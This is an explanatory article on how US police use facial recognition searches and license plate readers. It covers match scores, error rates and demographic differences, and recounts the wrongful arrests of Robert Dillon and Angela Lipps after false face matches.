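# Facial recognition and AI-assisted video review in US policing: the documented misidentifications and what they show

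## How police use face searches and camera networks

Police departments in the United States use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs of known people. The software returns the most similar faces. Automated license plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert the plates to text and store the records, so officers can look up where a car has been or get an alert when it passes a camera. Police credit both tools with helping to solve serious crimes. Officers have also stopped, arrested and jailed innocent people after a result was wrong, or after they took a correct result to prove more than it did. By July 2026, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization that represents several of these people, knew of fifteen wrongful arrests that followed a false face match.

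The software does only one early step in such a case. People choose the picture, pick a name from the results and decide what to do with it, and the lawsuits are at least as much about those choices as about the technology.

### A face search, step by step

A face search begins with a probe image, a picture of someone police cannot name, usually a still from a surveillance camera. An officer who exports the frame from the video file keeps the detail the camera recorded, while photographing the screen with a phone adds glare and loses resolution.

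Police allegedly used the cruder method in the case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. They arrested him in August 2024, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the July version of Dillon's lawsuit against the city, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff, alleges that an officer photographed a computer screen showing the footage, and that those photographs, poorly lit and with the face turned partly away, were used in the search. It makes both claims "upon information and belief", meaning that his lawyers believe them but cannot yet document them. The local news outlet Tidings noted in *Arrested by an Algorithm* that when Dillon first sued, in June 2026, the defendants had not yet had a full opportunity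 to respond in court.

The operator or the software then prepares the picture. A detector finds the face and may rotate, center and resize it, and some developers also brighten it, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The face image used for matching is typically only 112 to 256 pixels on a side, too small to show pores or individual hairs. Human examiners prefer much larger pictures, because a mole or scar that shows in one photograph and not in the other can rule a person out. Some products let investigators do more of the editing themselves. In 2022 Clearview AI, a private supplier, announced tools for enhancing badly lit or low-resolution pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Enhancement can make a face easier to look at, but it cannot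 restore detail that the camera did not record.

Next a neural network, a program that engineers train on very large sets of labeled photographs, converts the face into a template, which is a list of numbers. Training pushes the network to produce similar lists for two photographs of one person, whatever the light or expression, and dissimilar lists for photographs of two people. Comparing faces then becomes arithmetic. If a is the template of the probe image and b the template of a stored photograph, one possible measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

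s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Some systems compare two faces by the cosine similarity of the lists of numbers that represent them, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. Other systems use straight-line distance, and developers generally keep their exact method secret. Developers also choose the scale for the resulting similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 in one product and from 0 to 19,000 in another. The score is not the probability that the two pictures show the same person.

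The software compares the probe's template with those in a gallery, the database of known faces. One of the better programs searches 12 million faces in a few hundredths of a second. It returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order, usually with a name or record attached to each. According to the National Academies, police run these searches without a minimum similarity score in criminal investigations. The software therefore returns a list every time, even when the person in the probe image is not in the gallery and every face on the list belongs to someone else.

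A person then picks a possible match from the list. The right face may be far down the list or missing from it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that tests these programs, searched a badly blurred photograph against 12 million others. Most of the algorithms missed the true match, but one ranked it 16th and another 42nd. The 16th-place result gives investigators a lead they would otherwise lack, provided the reviewer rejects the 15 strangers who scored higher.

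In Dillon's case the reviewer was a sergeant in the Jacksonville sheriff's office, who answered a bulletin from the smaller Jacksonville Beach department. According to the complaint, the investigating officer's notes recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. His lawyers believe the sergeant gave the investigator only Dillon's name and score, without saying how many candidates the software had listed or how the others had scored.

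Police policies generally treat a search result as an investigative lead, which gives officers a reason to look further but does not by itself justify an arrest. Nick Ferrara, a detective sergeant in Gainesville, Florida, estimates in The Alligator's *Inside GPD's use of facial recognition technology* (2026) that he has run more than 30,000 searches and that about a quarter produced leads. Detectives then check details such as where the person lives and any past dealings with police. The share of searches that produce leads does not measure accuracy, because a lead can point to the wrong person.

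### Verification, search and watchlist alert

Unlocking a phone with a face uses the same kind of template, but the task is much easier. The phone compares one new picture with one stored picture and unlocks if the similarity score exceeds a cutoff. Engineers call this one-to-one verification, and border officers use it to check a traveler against a passport photo. The person cooperates, the camera is close, and if a phone rejects its owner, the owner can try again.

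A police face search is one-to-many, meaning it compares a single probe image with a gallery that may hold millions of people. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), explains that each extra face in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to get a high match score. Face unlock on a phone only compares a face with the owner's, so its reliability is a poor guide to that of a police search that starts with an image from a gas station camera.

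A watchlist system continuously compares every face that passes a camera with a stored list of people the operator wants to spot. Casinos list card cheats and compulsive gamblers, and shops list people they suspect of stealing. Almost everybody who walks in is on no list, so the operator has to set a similarity score below which the software returns nothing. If the software wrongly flags one visitor in a thousand at that cutoff, a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would get about ten false alerts daily. If few listed people turn up, most alerts will be false.

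The drugstore chain Rite Aid ran such a system in some of its stores from 2012 to 2020. Staff confronted customers over false matches and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the FAS researchers. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. London's Metropolitan Police use mounted cameras in a similar way and report 100 arrests. In the US, a business can also call the police about a match from its own cameras, as a casino in Reno, Nevada, did in 2023.

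### Whose photographs police search

Many police searches compare a face with the government's own booking photographs and, in some states, driver's license photos. One of the oldest such systems is in Florida, where the Pinellas County sheriff's office has run the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES, now often called FACESNXT) since 2001 and lets agencies across the state use it. According to the ACLU's lawyers, by 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images and at least 196 agencies could search it.

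Other sources give different counts of the agencies with access. The *Pinellas County Sheriff's Office* entry in the Atlas of Surveillance, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives more than 275 and lists Idemia as the vendor. Florida Trend's *Florida law enforcement's new tools of the trade* gives 269 agencies and about 4,600 queries a month. All of these counts include any agency with access, regardless of how often it searches, if at all.

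The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), a Georgetown Law report, found that about 22 million of the 33 million faces in the Pinellas County system came from Florida licenses and ID cards, not from arrests. Officers did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search. Asked whether his office audited searches for misuse, Sheriff Bob Gualtieri said, "No, not really." Pinellas has since put some rules in writing. A 2022 agreement with the police in Winter Springs, which Tidings reviewed, covers training, audits and limits on use.

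Clearview AI built its gallery by copying pictures from websites and social media, so people with no driver's license or arrest record can appear in it through a public photograph. The company advertises more than 70 billion images, up from 20 billion in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*. Clearview reported 3,100 US law enforcement clients in 2022 and later announced that police searches had doubled in a year to two million, according to The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*.

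Those figures come from the seller, but journalists have also found wide use. BuzzFeed News used search data to identify 1,803 public agencies whose employees had used or tested Clearview before February 2020, often without their leaders' knowledge. Airport police in Nashville have had the tool since May 2020 (Pipitone, *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*). The federal Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before posting a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases (Kimery 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). Gainesville runs Clearview alongside FACESNXT, with about 17 active users.

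FAS researchers estimate that ten percent of US police departments use face recognition. Its reach is probably wider, because officers can receive a result without running a search themselves. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe a Maryland bank fraud case in which a bank's investigator sent a suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The bank gave police her name without telling them who had run the search. Hundreds of departments in Michigan and Florida can use statewide programs, but it is unknown how many do, according to a January 2025 Washington Post investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

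### Plate readers, hot lists and vehicle searches

A plate reader has a simpler task than a face search because it reads printed characters, and it scans every vehicle that passes. The camera photographs the vehicle, and software converts the plate to text, which the system stores with the picture, place and time. The City of Boulder, Colorado, says on its *Flock Safety* page that cameras from Flock Safety, the leading US supplier, also capture make, model and color. The system uses no facial recognition and stores no names or addresses. To link a car to a person, an officer has to look up the plate in registration records, which identify the owner but not necessarily the driver.

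Police can give the system a hot list of wanted plates, such as those of stolen cars or a vehicle from a child abduction alert. The software compares every new reading with the list and alerts officers when one matches. This works like a watchlist alert for faces, except that a plate number either matches or doesn't, with no degrees of resemblance. An alert can still mislead officers if the camera misread a character or the list is out of date.

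Officers can also search past readings for a particular plate. In January 2024 the Jacksonville Beach investigator asked for readings of Dillon's two vehicles over the three days around the McDonald's incident. An analyst found no readings of either vehicle in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach, and Dillon's lawyers say the investigator left this out of the warrant application. The lack of readings counted in Dillon's favor, though it was weak evidence on its own because cameras cover only some roads and a person can travel in somebody else's car.

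When police have no plate number, they can run a vehicle search, which checks stored images for vehicles that match a description, such as a white pickup near a certain junction between nine and ten at night. As with a candidate list, the vehicles returned fit the description, but the right one may not be among them.

How far back officers can search license plate readings varies by city. Boulder keeps readings for 30 days. Richmond, Virginia, which has 99 fixed Flock cameras, keeps readings for 21 days, the period state law allows outside specific investigations, according to the Richmond Police Department's *Flock Safety* page. Departments can also open their records to one another, which turns local cameras into a network. Boulder switched off out-of-state searches in June 2025. Richmond shares only within Virginia, and an audit there in early 2026 found that a sergeant had looked up a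 vehicle for an FBI agent working on a homicide in Washington, D.C. Florida went further in September 2026 and ordered plate readers removed from all state highway rights of way, over the objections of some law enforcement leaders around Tampa Bay, Jones (2026) reported in *FDOT camera ban*.

### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

Reasonable suspicion is the legal standard for a brief investigative stop. It requires more than a hunch: an officer needs specific facts that point to a crime and to a particular person or vehicle. If a homeowner reports that a burglar has just driven off in a white van with a ladder on the roof, and an officer sees such a van two streets away five minutes later, the officer may stop it and question the driver for as long as a quick check takes. An arrest would be premature because many white vans carry ladders.

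An arrest requires a higher standard, probable cause, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed the crime. A conviction requires much stronger proof. An officer who looks through the van's window and sees the homeowner's television, with the family name engraved on the back, very likely has probable cause. When officers want a warrant first, they set out their facts under oath and a judge decides whether those facts amount to probable cause, so the decision depends on what the officers include and leave out. Under the St. Petersburg police policy that Tidings describes, a face search result alone is not probable cause.

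## What a match score does and does not say

The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case does not mean there was a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man at the McDonald's. Some products display a confidence level instead of a similarity score, but FAS researchers warn that it may not correspond to the probability that the match is correct. At the Reno casino, a "100 percent" match identified the wrong man. To convert a score into a probability, an investigator would have to know how often strangers score that high, how many strangers are in the gallery, and how likely the gallery is to include the culprit's photograph.

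### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Each developer picks its own scale, so scores from different programs cannot be compared directly. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, who works on the face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the scores that four programs produced for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia program from 2024 scored the pair at 6,803.72 and a Paravision program from 2025 scored it at 0.4118, and both are strong matches. An NEC program from 2014 scored it at 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match.

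The false match rate (FMR) makes such numbers comparable. Testers run a great many comparisons between photographs of different people and count how many reach a given score T:

FMR(T) = (comparisons of two different people that score T or higher) / (all comparisons of two different people)

Fewer than 1 in 2 million pairs of strangers score as high as the Lennon pair did on the Idemia and Paravision programs. On NEC's program, about 1 in 500 do. A fourth program, from Cogent, gave the Lennon pair a score of 2,521, and almost half of all pairs of strangers score at least that high on it. An investigator can learn very little from a score of 93 without knowing how often two strangers reach 93 on the same software with a probe image as poor as the one in Dillon's case.

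The operator's cutoff is called a threshold, and a stricter one produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. FAS researchers recount a test in which the ACLU ran Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80 percent, and it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to other people's booking photos. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 percent for law enforcement. The ACLU answered that a system with such inaccurate default settings was dangerous. The test also shows that the percentage was not a probability. If it had been, at least four in five of those 28 matches should have been right, but all were wrong.

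A search of a whole gallery needs its own error rates. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, define two. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers searches for people who are not in the gallery, where the right answer is nobody:

FPIR(N, T) = (searches for people outside the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring T or higher) / (all searches for people outside the gallery)

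The false negative identification rate (FNIR) covers searches for people who are in it:

FNIR(N, R, T) = (searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person among the top R candidates with a score of T or higher) / (all searches for people in the gallery)

N is the number of people in the gallery, and R is how far down the candidate list the reviewer looks.

Raising the score threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones. In the 2021 tests on 12 million booking photos, the best programs missed the right person about one time in 1,000 with no threshold. NIST then raised the threshold until only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database returned anybody. At that setting, the two best programs missed 3 to 5 percent of the people who were in the database, and the other leading programs mostly missed more than 8 percent. Old or poor photographs of the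 right person had scored lower than the best lookalikes, so no threshold could separate them cleanly.

### Why a search always returns someone

Police usually search without a minimum match score, so they get a list of candidates even when the culprit is not in the gallery. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive identification rate is then 100 percent, and that a human reviewer has to reject every wrong candidate.

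Clearview AI's software applies a threshold, but the operator can lower it. In Grother's illustration, the best candidate scores 43.1 and the next 42.8, so the search returns nothing with the threshold at 45 and two leads with it at 42. An investigator who receives the two leads has no better evidence than one who receives nothing, because the probe image and the gallery are the same in both searches.

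Simple arithmetic shows how fast false matches build up as a gallery grows. Suppose two strangers score above the threshold once in a million comparisons, roughly the rate Apple quotes for Face ID. In a search of N people, the expected number of strangers above the threshold is N × FMR, and the chance of getting at least one is approximately:

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If a program falsely matches one in a million pairs of different people, a search of a 10,000-person gallery has about a 1 percent chance of returning at least one stranger. With one million people in the gallery, the chance is 63 percent. With 12 million, the search would return about a dozen strangers on average and would almost never return none. Grother and colleagues calculated that, to limit false positives in a 12-million gallery to one search in 400, a program can make only about one false match in 5 billion comparisons.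 These figures are approximate, since they treat the comparisons as independent and some programs adjust their scores for gallery size.

A larger gallery also tends to hold closer lookalikes, because adding people can raise the highest score among the strangers but can't lower it. The person in a room of a hundred who most resembles a burglar may share little more than his beard and hairline, but a gallery of 12 million may well include someone his neighbors would mistake for him. It may also include a relative. Twins, triplets and other multiples made up 3.2 percent of US births in 2022, and Grother and colleagues estimated that hundreds of thousands of the people in NIST's booking-photo collection are twins. A search for one twin would typically list the other first or second.

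An innocent person at the top of a list from a very large gallery often looks like the culprit, so carefully comparing the two photographs may not clear them.

### How likely is the top candidate to be the culprit?

Larger galleries are more likely to include the culprit, though. That probability, p, matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it isn't a property of the software. A statewide set of driver's license photos probably contains most adults who live in the state, but a county's booking photos may well not contain a thief who was passing through.

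Bayes' rule combines p with the two error rates. If a search with a threshold returns a candidate, then:

P(culprit | match) = p(1 − FNIR) / [p(1 − FNIR) + (1 − p) × FPIR]

The top half is the chance that the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds them. The bottom half adds the chance that the culprit is absent and the software returns a stranger. (This leaves out the rarer case where the culprit is in the gallery but a stranger outranks them. Including it would lower the answer a little.)

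FAS researchers report that, as of early 2025, the best program in NIST's tests missed a person who was in the gallery in 0.05 percent of searches (its FNIR) and returned a stranger when the person was not there in 0.3 percent (its FPIR). Those rates are for a gallery of 1.6 million booking photos and a probe image as good as a booking photo. If police ran 10,000 such searches and the culprit was in the gallery in half of them, the software would find the culprit in about 4,998 of those 5,000. In the other 5,000, it would return a stranger 15 times. A match would therefore be right 4,998 times out of 5,013, or 99.7 percent of the time.

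Now suppose the culprit is in the gallery in only 1 percent of 10,000 searches. The software finds the culprit in 99 or 100 of those 100 searches, but it also returns a stranger in about 30 of the other 9,900. A match is now correct 77 percent of the time, although the software, the photographs and the threshold have not changed.

Surveillance stills are usually much lower in quality than booking photos. The table also includes a poor still, for which I assumed an FNIR of 30 percent and an FPIR of 10 percent.

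The last column is for searches without a threshold, which is how police usually search. It is based on the assumption that the software ranks the culprit first in 80 percent of searches where the culprit is in the gallery.

| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Booking-quality probe, threshold | Poor still, threshold | Poor still, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% | 88% | 40% |
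| 10% | 97% | 44% | 8% |
| 1% | 77% | 7% | 0.8% |

Without a threshold, the software always returns a top candidate, even if the culprit is not in the database. The probability that this candidate is the culprit is p, the probability that the culprit is in the database, multiplied by the probability that the software ranks a culprit who is in it first. This probability cannot exceed p, even if the software is perfect. A reviewer who rejects a candidate because of a weak score is applying an informal threshold, which provides part of the benefit of a formal one if the reviewer knows what a weak score looks like on that product.

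Evidence from outside the software then changes the probability again. The 44 percent in the middle of the table is odds of 7 to 9 that the candidate is the culprit. If officers learn that the candidate lives hundreds of miles from the crime, and that is 20 times as common among wrongly matched people as among real culprits, the odds fall to 7 to 180, or about 4 percent. A fingerprint at the scene could raise the odds by as large a factor. These inputs are guesses, and in a real case nobody knows p exactly, but an investigator who skips the checks has only the probability from the search.

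### "Over 99 percent accurate"

The industry replies that critics are describing old technology. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), which the trade group updated in July 2026, questions whether the science supports claims that face matching is inaccurate, particularly for women and minorities.

The error rate of the best facial recognition programs on booking photos fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, according to FAS researchers. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had ranked first in NIST's latest one-to-many tests on booking photos, including the 12-million gallery, and had cut its errors on border photos by more than 40 percent from its 2025 entry.

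ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's software had an FNIR of 0.15 percent at an FPIR of 0.001, and concluded that it "correctly identified individuals 99.85 percent of the time". That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery. It leaves out searches for people who were not, which is where an innocent person is most at risk. It also depends on a threshold strict enough to keep false positives to one search in 1,000, and a police search without a threshold lacks that protection.

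Photo quality matters just as much. A booking photo comes from an attended camera, with the subject facing forward in decent light. FAS researchers describe a NIST test of the program that was best on booking photos. When it searched visa portraits using pictures from an airport-style kiosk, it missed about one person in 30, compared with one in 500 on booking photos. The kiosk pictures were still better than a lot of surveillance footage.

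Grother says a face search will succeed 100 percent of the time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the database contains a photograph of the person that is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image's quality stays within limits he calls the capture envelope. Those limits allow the head to turn or tilt by no more than about 5 to 8 degrees.

Modern programs often succeed with images well outside that range. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, when he used pictures with heavy shadow and even a 2014 photograph in full profile. But one picture did not bring him up in the top 50, and another worked for only one algorithm, which ranked him 15th. A detective with a poor image therefore has a fair chance of a correct result, but no simple way to tell whether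 the result is wrong.

Old gallery photographs also cause misses, especially of people who were young when photographed. Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens.

A department may not be running the program that scored best in the test. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a risk and urges agencies to update. Florida's FACES system uses Idemia software, but Idemia's 2026 entry did not exist when the Jacksonville sergeant searched for the man in the McDonald's video.

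### What poor images do to the errors

Researchers have trouble testing facial recognition on police images because they seldom know for certain who is in them. Two groups have used computer-generated faces instead. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) used a synthetic dataset and a controlled facial lineup to imitate forensic conditions, and found that accuracy dropped from above 95 percent to as low as 65 percent. The study tested two programs, and its results are three years old.

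In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested which kinds of image degradation cause which errors. They generated 50,000 faces and drew 167 of them as a gallery, with a mix of race and sex close to that of the US population. They searched the gallery with 167 probe images, 83 of which had a correct match in it. They degraded the probe images in steps by changing contrast, brightness, motion blur, head position or resolution, one at a time. They compared the faces using ArcFace, an open-source recognition model, at the threshold its developers recommend, and repeated the procedure 256 times with fresh samples.

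Misses rose as the images got worse, most steeply with blur and low resolution, but false positives peaked when images were close to their original quality. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that damage lowers all the similarity scores, including those between strangers, so fewer strangers reach the threshold. The pattern worries them because investigators are least likely to question a match when the picture looks good. The highest false positive rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate.

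A blurry still can put innocent people at risk, because the protection in the experiment comes from the threshold. In a search without one, lower scores protect nobody, because someone still ranks first, and blur makes that person less likely to be the culprit. A result that the experiment counts as a miss would give police a list of strangers. The experiment's gallery of 167 is also tens of thousands of times smaller than the ones police use.

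In Grother's slides, the software gave a high score when he compared a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels with a larger image of a different person. Turning the head to the side raised both the miss rate and the false match rate. He advises against running such images through the software at all. His findings may differ from those of Cuellar and colleagues because the algorithms and the kinds of damage differ. Cuellar and colleagues also acknowledge that their synthetic faces may be less varied than real ones and that real footage usually has several defects at once.

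Overall, they judge the technology favorably. They argue that even in the worst conditions it is much more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, and they list a false positive rate of 0.0001 percent for facial recognition against 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison. But the facial recognition figure comes from a test of one-to-one verification on good images. It means one error in a million comparisons, and at that rate a search of 12 million faces would produce about 12 false matches on average. They add that accuracy in practice depends on what users do to the pictures, and cite an officer who pasted facial features from sharper photographs onto a poor image of a suspect before searching.

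### Differences by race, sex and age

In December 2019 NIST published its first large study of how error rates vary between demographic groups. In some one-to-many tests, it set the threshold so that searches for white men who were not in the gallery produced false positives at a chosen rate, such as 3 in 1,000, then counted false positives for other groups at the same threshold. False positives varied much more between groups than misses did. Many algorithms produced far more false positives for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, and in one-to-many searches the rates were especially high for Black women. Some algorithms showed little difference between groups.

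Seven years later the programs are much more accurate overall, but the gaps between groups have not closed consistently. FAS researchers looked at NIST's one-to-one results for the ten best programs as of March 2025. On average, these produced about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The most extreme comparison for the top program, West African women over 65 against Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, gave a ratio of 358. Such ratios are noisy because the groups are small, and wrong labels or different cameras in different countries can inflate them. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the researchers that in practice his company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. Some developers have reduced their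 gaps since 2018, while others' gaps have grown.

One-to-many results from 2026 still show large differences in false positive rates between demographic groups. Grother gives an example in which the threshold allows false positives in 0.2 percent of searches overall, but the rate is about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes, however, that the top-ranked algorithms now show very low differentials, and IDEMIA Public Security says its 2026 entry is in the top tier for fairness on false positives. The size of these differences therefore depends heavily on which program a department buys.

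Even a small gap in false positive rates between groups can matter in a search, because it applies to each comparison. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* acknowledges that false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, but adds that the absolute gaps are often below one percentage point. Defenders of the technology often cite absolute gaps instead of ratios, which is a good argument when the use is unlocking a phone but a much weaker one when it is a search. The top program's false match rate ran from about 1 in 15,000 for the best-served group to about 1 in 50 for the worst. In a gallery of 100,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe image, the first rate would put about seven strangers above the threshold and the second about 2,000.

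Nobody has measured demographic differences in error rates well on surveillance footage. NIST's demographic tests use pictures of roughly passport-control quality, and FAS researchers cite some evidence that the gaps widen as the task gets harder. In an experiment by Cuellar and colleagues, false positives were generally highest for Black people, particularly Black women, and often lowest for white men. As the images got worse, that gap shrank, but the gap in missed matches grew.

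Without a threshold, a group with a high false match rate is still at a disadvantage. Every search returns a list, but the strangers at the top have higher scores when the suspect is from that group, which makes them look more convincing. The makeup of the gallery can add to this, as Amazon argued in its dispute with the ACLU. If police have arrested members of one group more often, the gallery contains more of their booking photos, and a search for a suspect from that group can match more innocent people. Most people known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black, but Dillon is white, and searching a poor image against millions of faces can produce a convincing stranger whatever the suspect's race.

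## When a lead is treated as an identification

The Fargo Police Department in North Dakota changed its facial recognition rules in March 2026, after its case against a Tennessee woman had collapsed. Under *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), its officers must treat a search result as "an investigative lead only and not a positive identification of any person".

With a lead, a detective can check where the person lives, whether they were at work or in jail on the day of the crime, and whether their height and tattoos match the suspect's. The detective can also question them by phone or seek their bank and phone records. An identification is a conclusion that this is the person police are looking for. An officer with good grounds for that conclusion can swear to a judge that there is probable cause and ask for an arrest warrant. Officers elsewhere can then act on the warrant without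 repeating the investigation, so a mistake the judge misses will probably not be discovered until after the arrest.

Before that point, police need to conclude both that the person on the candidate list is the person in the picture and that the person in the picture committed the crime. A face search bears only on the first conclusion.

### What counts as a check

After a search, officers usually at least compare the two photographs side by side. A detective who sees a resemblance has learned very little, because the software picked that person for the resemblance. A useful check is one that an innocent lookalike would probably fail.

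Suppose a search uses a poor still, there is a one-in-ten chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and a match is right about 44 percent of the time. If detectives see a likeness in 95 percent of correct matches and 80 percent of wrong ones, a detective's agreement raises the chance that the match is right only to 48 percent. Suppose the detective checks phone records instead. If a phone near the scene is 50 times as common among culprits as among lookalikes, finding the candidate's phone there raises the chance from 44 percent to about 97. If a phone in another state is 50 times as common among lookalikes, finding it there lowers the chance to below 2 percent. These inputs are invented, but phone records would still be a much stronger check if the inputs changed a lot.

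Investigators can also mistake a criminal record for confirmation of a match. If the gallery consists of booking photos, every candidate has been arrested before, so an arrest record doesn't help distinguish the culprit from the lookalikes.

A critic quoted in A&E's coverage of the Fargo case compares a face match to an anonymous tip, which police would try hard to confirm or rule out before acting on it. The comparison is useful for deciding what to do next, because a match or a tip may be right, but neither comes with a reliable estimate of how often such information is correct.

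### The Fargo bank thefts

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Surveillance cameras filmed her. Police in neighboring West Fargo were investigating a similar case and had Clearview AI. Their chief, Pete Nielsen, said the department had used the software since 2020 and allowed only two trained officers to run it, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.

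West Fargo police ran the photograph on a fake ID through facial recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Elizabethton, Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota.

Fargo detectives received the result and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photos. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, admitted this in March 2026 and pointed out that someone who uses a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Even a perfect match would only have identified the face on the card. From the search alone, police could not know whether that face belonged to the thief, Lipps or a third woman.

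The two departments responded differently to the same name. West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their city. Fargo police sent their case to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on June 2. On July 1 a judge signed a warrant for Lipps's arrest that covered extradition from any state. The departments were investigating separate incidents and may have had different evidence, but the comparison shows that police can receive a match from this software and not seek an arrest.

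Zibolski told CNN that investigators had also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI". Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. According to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), the detective looked at her social media and driver's license photo. A detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land, which drew on records obtained by the television station WDAY. No one from the department contacted her before the arrest.

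Those steps were all comparisons of appearance, as the software's search had been. Lipps's lawyers argue that even these comparisons should have cleared her, because she and the woman on the surveillance video differ in build, facial features and tattoos. The lawyers also say they have seen no sign that anyone tried to find out whether she had traveled to North Dakota, and that officers knew she lived in Tennessee.

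Zibolski at first defended the arrest by saying that the State's Attorney had reviewed the investigation and issued charges, and that a judge had then reviewed it and authorized extradition (quoted in Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). Both reviews took place, but a prosecutor or judge who reads that a suspect matches in face, build and hairstyle cannot easily tell that the match began with a picture on a forged card, particularly when the detectives themselves had misunderstood which pictures West Fargo had used.

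### 163 days in jail

US Marshals arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025. According to her complaint, she was outside her home, babysitting a neighbor's children. Accounts of how long she spent in jail range from 108 days to six months, and the Fargo police timeline that Coen published explains most of the difference. The 108 days cover only her detention in Tennessee, which lasted until the Cass County Jail in Fargo booked her in on October 30. Cass County held her for another 55 days, until December 24.

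She was held for a total of 163 days, or about five months and ten days, which much of the coverage of her lawsuit rounds up to six months. The police timeline gives her release date as December 23, the day the authorities agreed to drop the charges, but Zibolski and most news reports say December 24.

Responsibility for the 108 days is less clear. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), her complaint attributes the delay to alleged probation violations in Tennessee that had to be resolved before extradition. Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether the cause was a probation violation or a fight over extradition. Tennessee notified Cass County on October 20 that it had her extradition waiver, but her lawyers say they have seen an email from the day of her arrest telling North Dakota officers she was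 in custody. The Fargo warrant started her detention, but something else may have prolonged it.

She was held in North Dakota for 55 days partly because she could not pay the $100,000 bond set by a court. Fargo police say they did not learn that she was in the local jail until December 5, more than five weeks after she arrived. Zibolski said the county had no easy way of telling his department that someone wanted on one of its felony warrants was in custody.

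Lipps's court-appointed lawyer found bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The defense told the State's Attorney about its evidence on December 12, a detective interviewed her on December 19, and the charges were dropped by December 23. Police would probably have needed a court order or subpoena to get the bank records themselves in June, but they could have called her to ask where she had been.

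Lipps lost her home, her car and her dog while she was in jail. She said the jail released her into a North Dakota winter without a coat or a way home. Zibolski disputes this, saying that a detective offered to pay for a hotel room and arrange a ride, that Lipps declined, and that the jail keeps winter clothing for people who ask for it.

### Fargo's reply and the lawsuit

On March 17, 2026, Zibolski said that reporters had left out important context and that the process had "a number of checks and balances", according to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). Two days later, more than eight months after the judge signed the warrant, he learned that the lead had come from West Fargo's software and a picture on a fake ID.

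Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reported that on March 24 he said there were steps "we overlooked" and called the case a big training issue. He stopped his officers from using other police departments' face searches and sent the surveillance photos to the state's intelligence center, which returned the names of other potential suspects, also only as leads.

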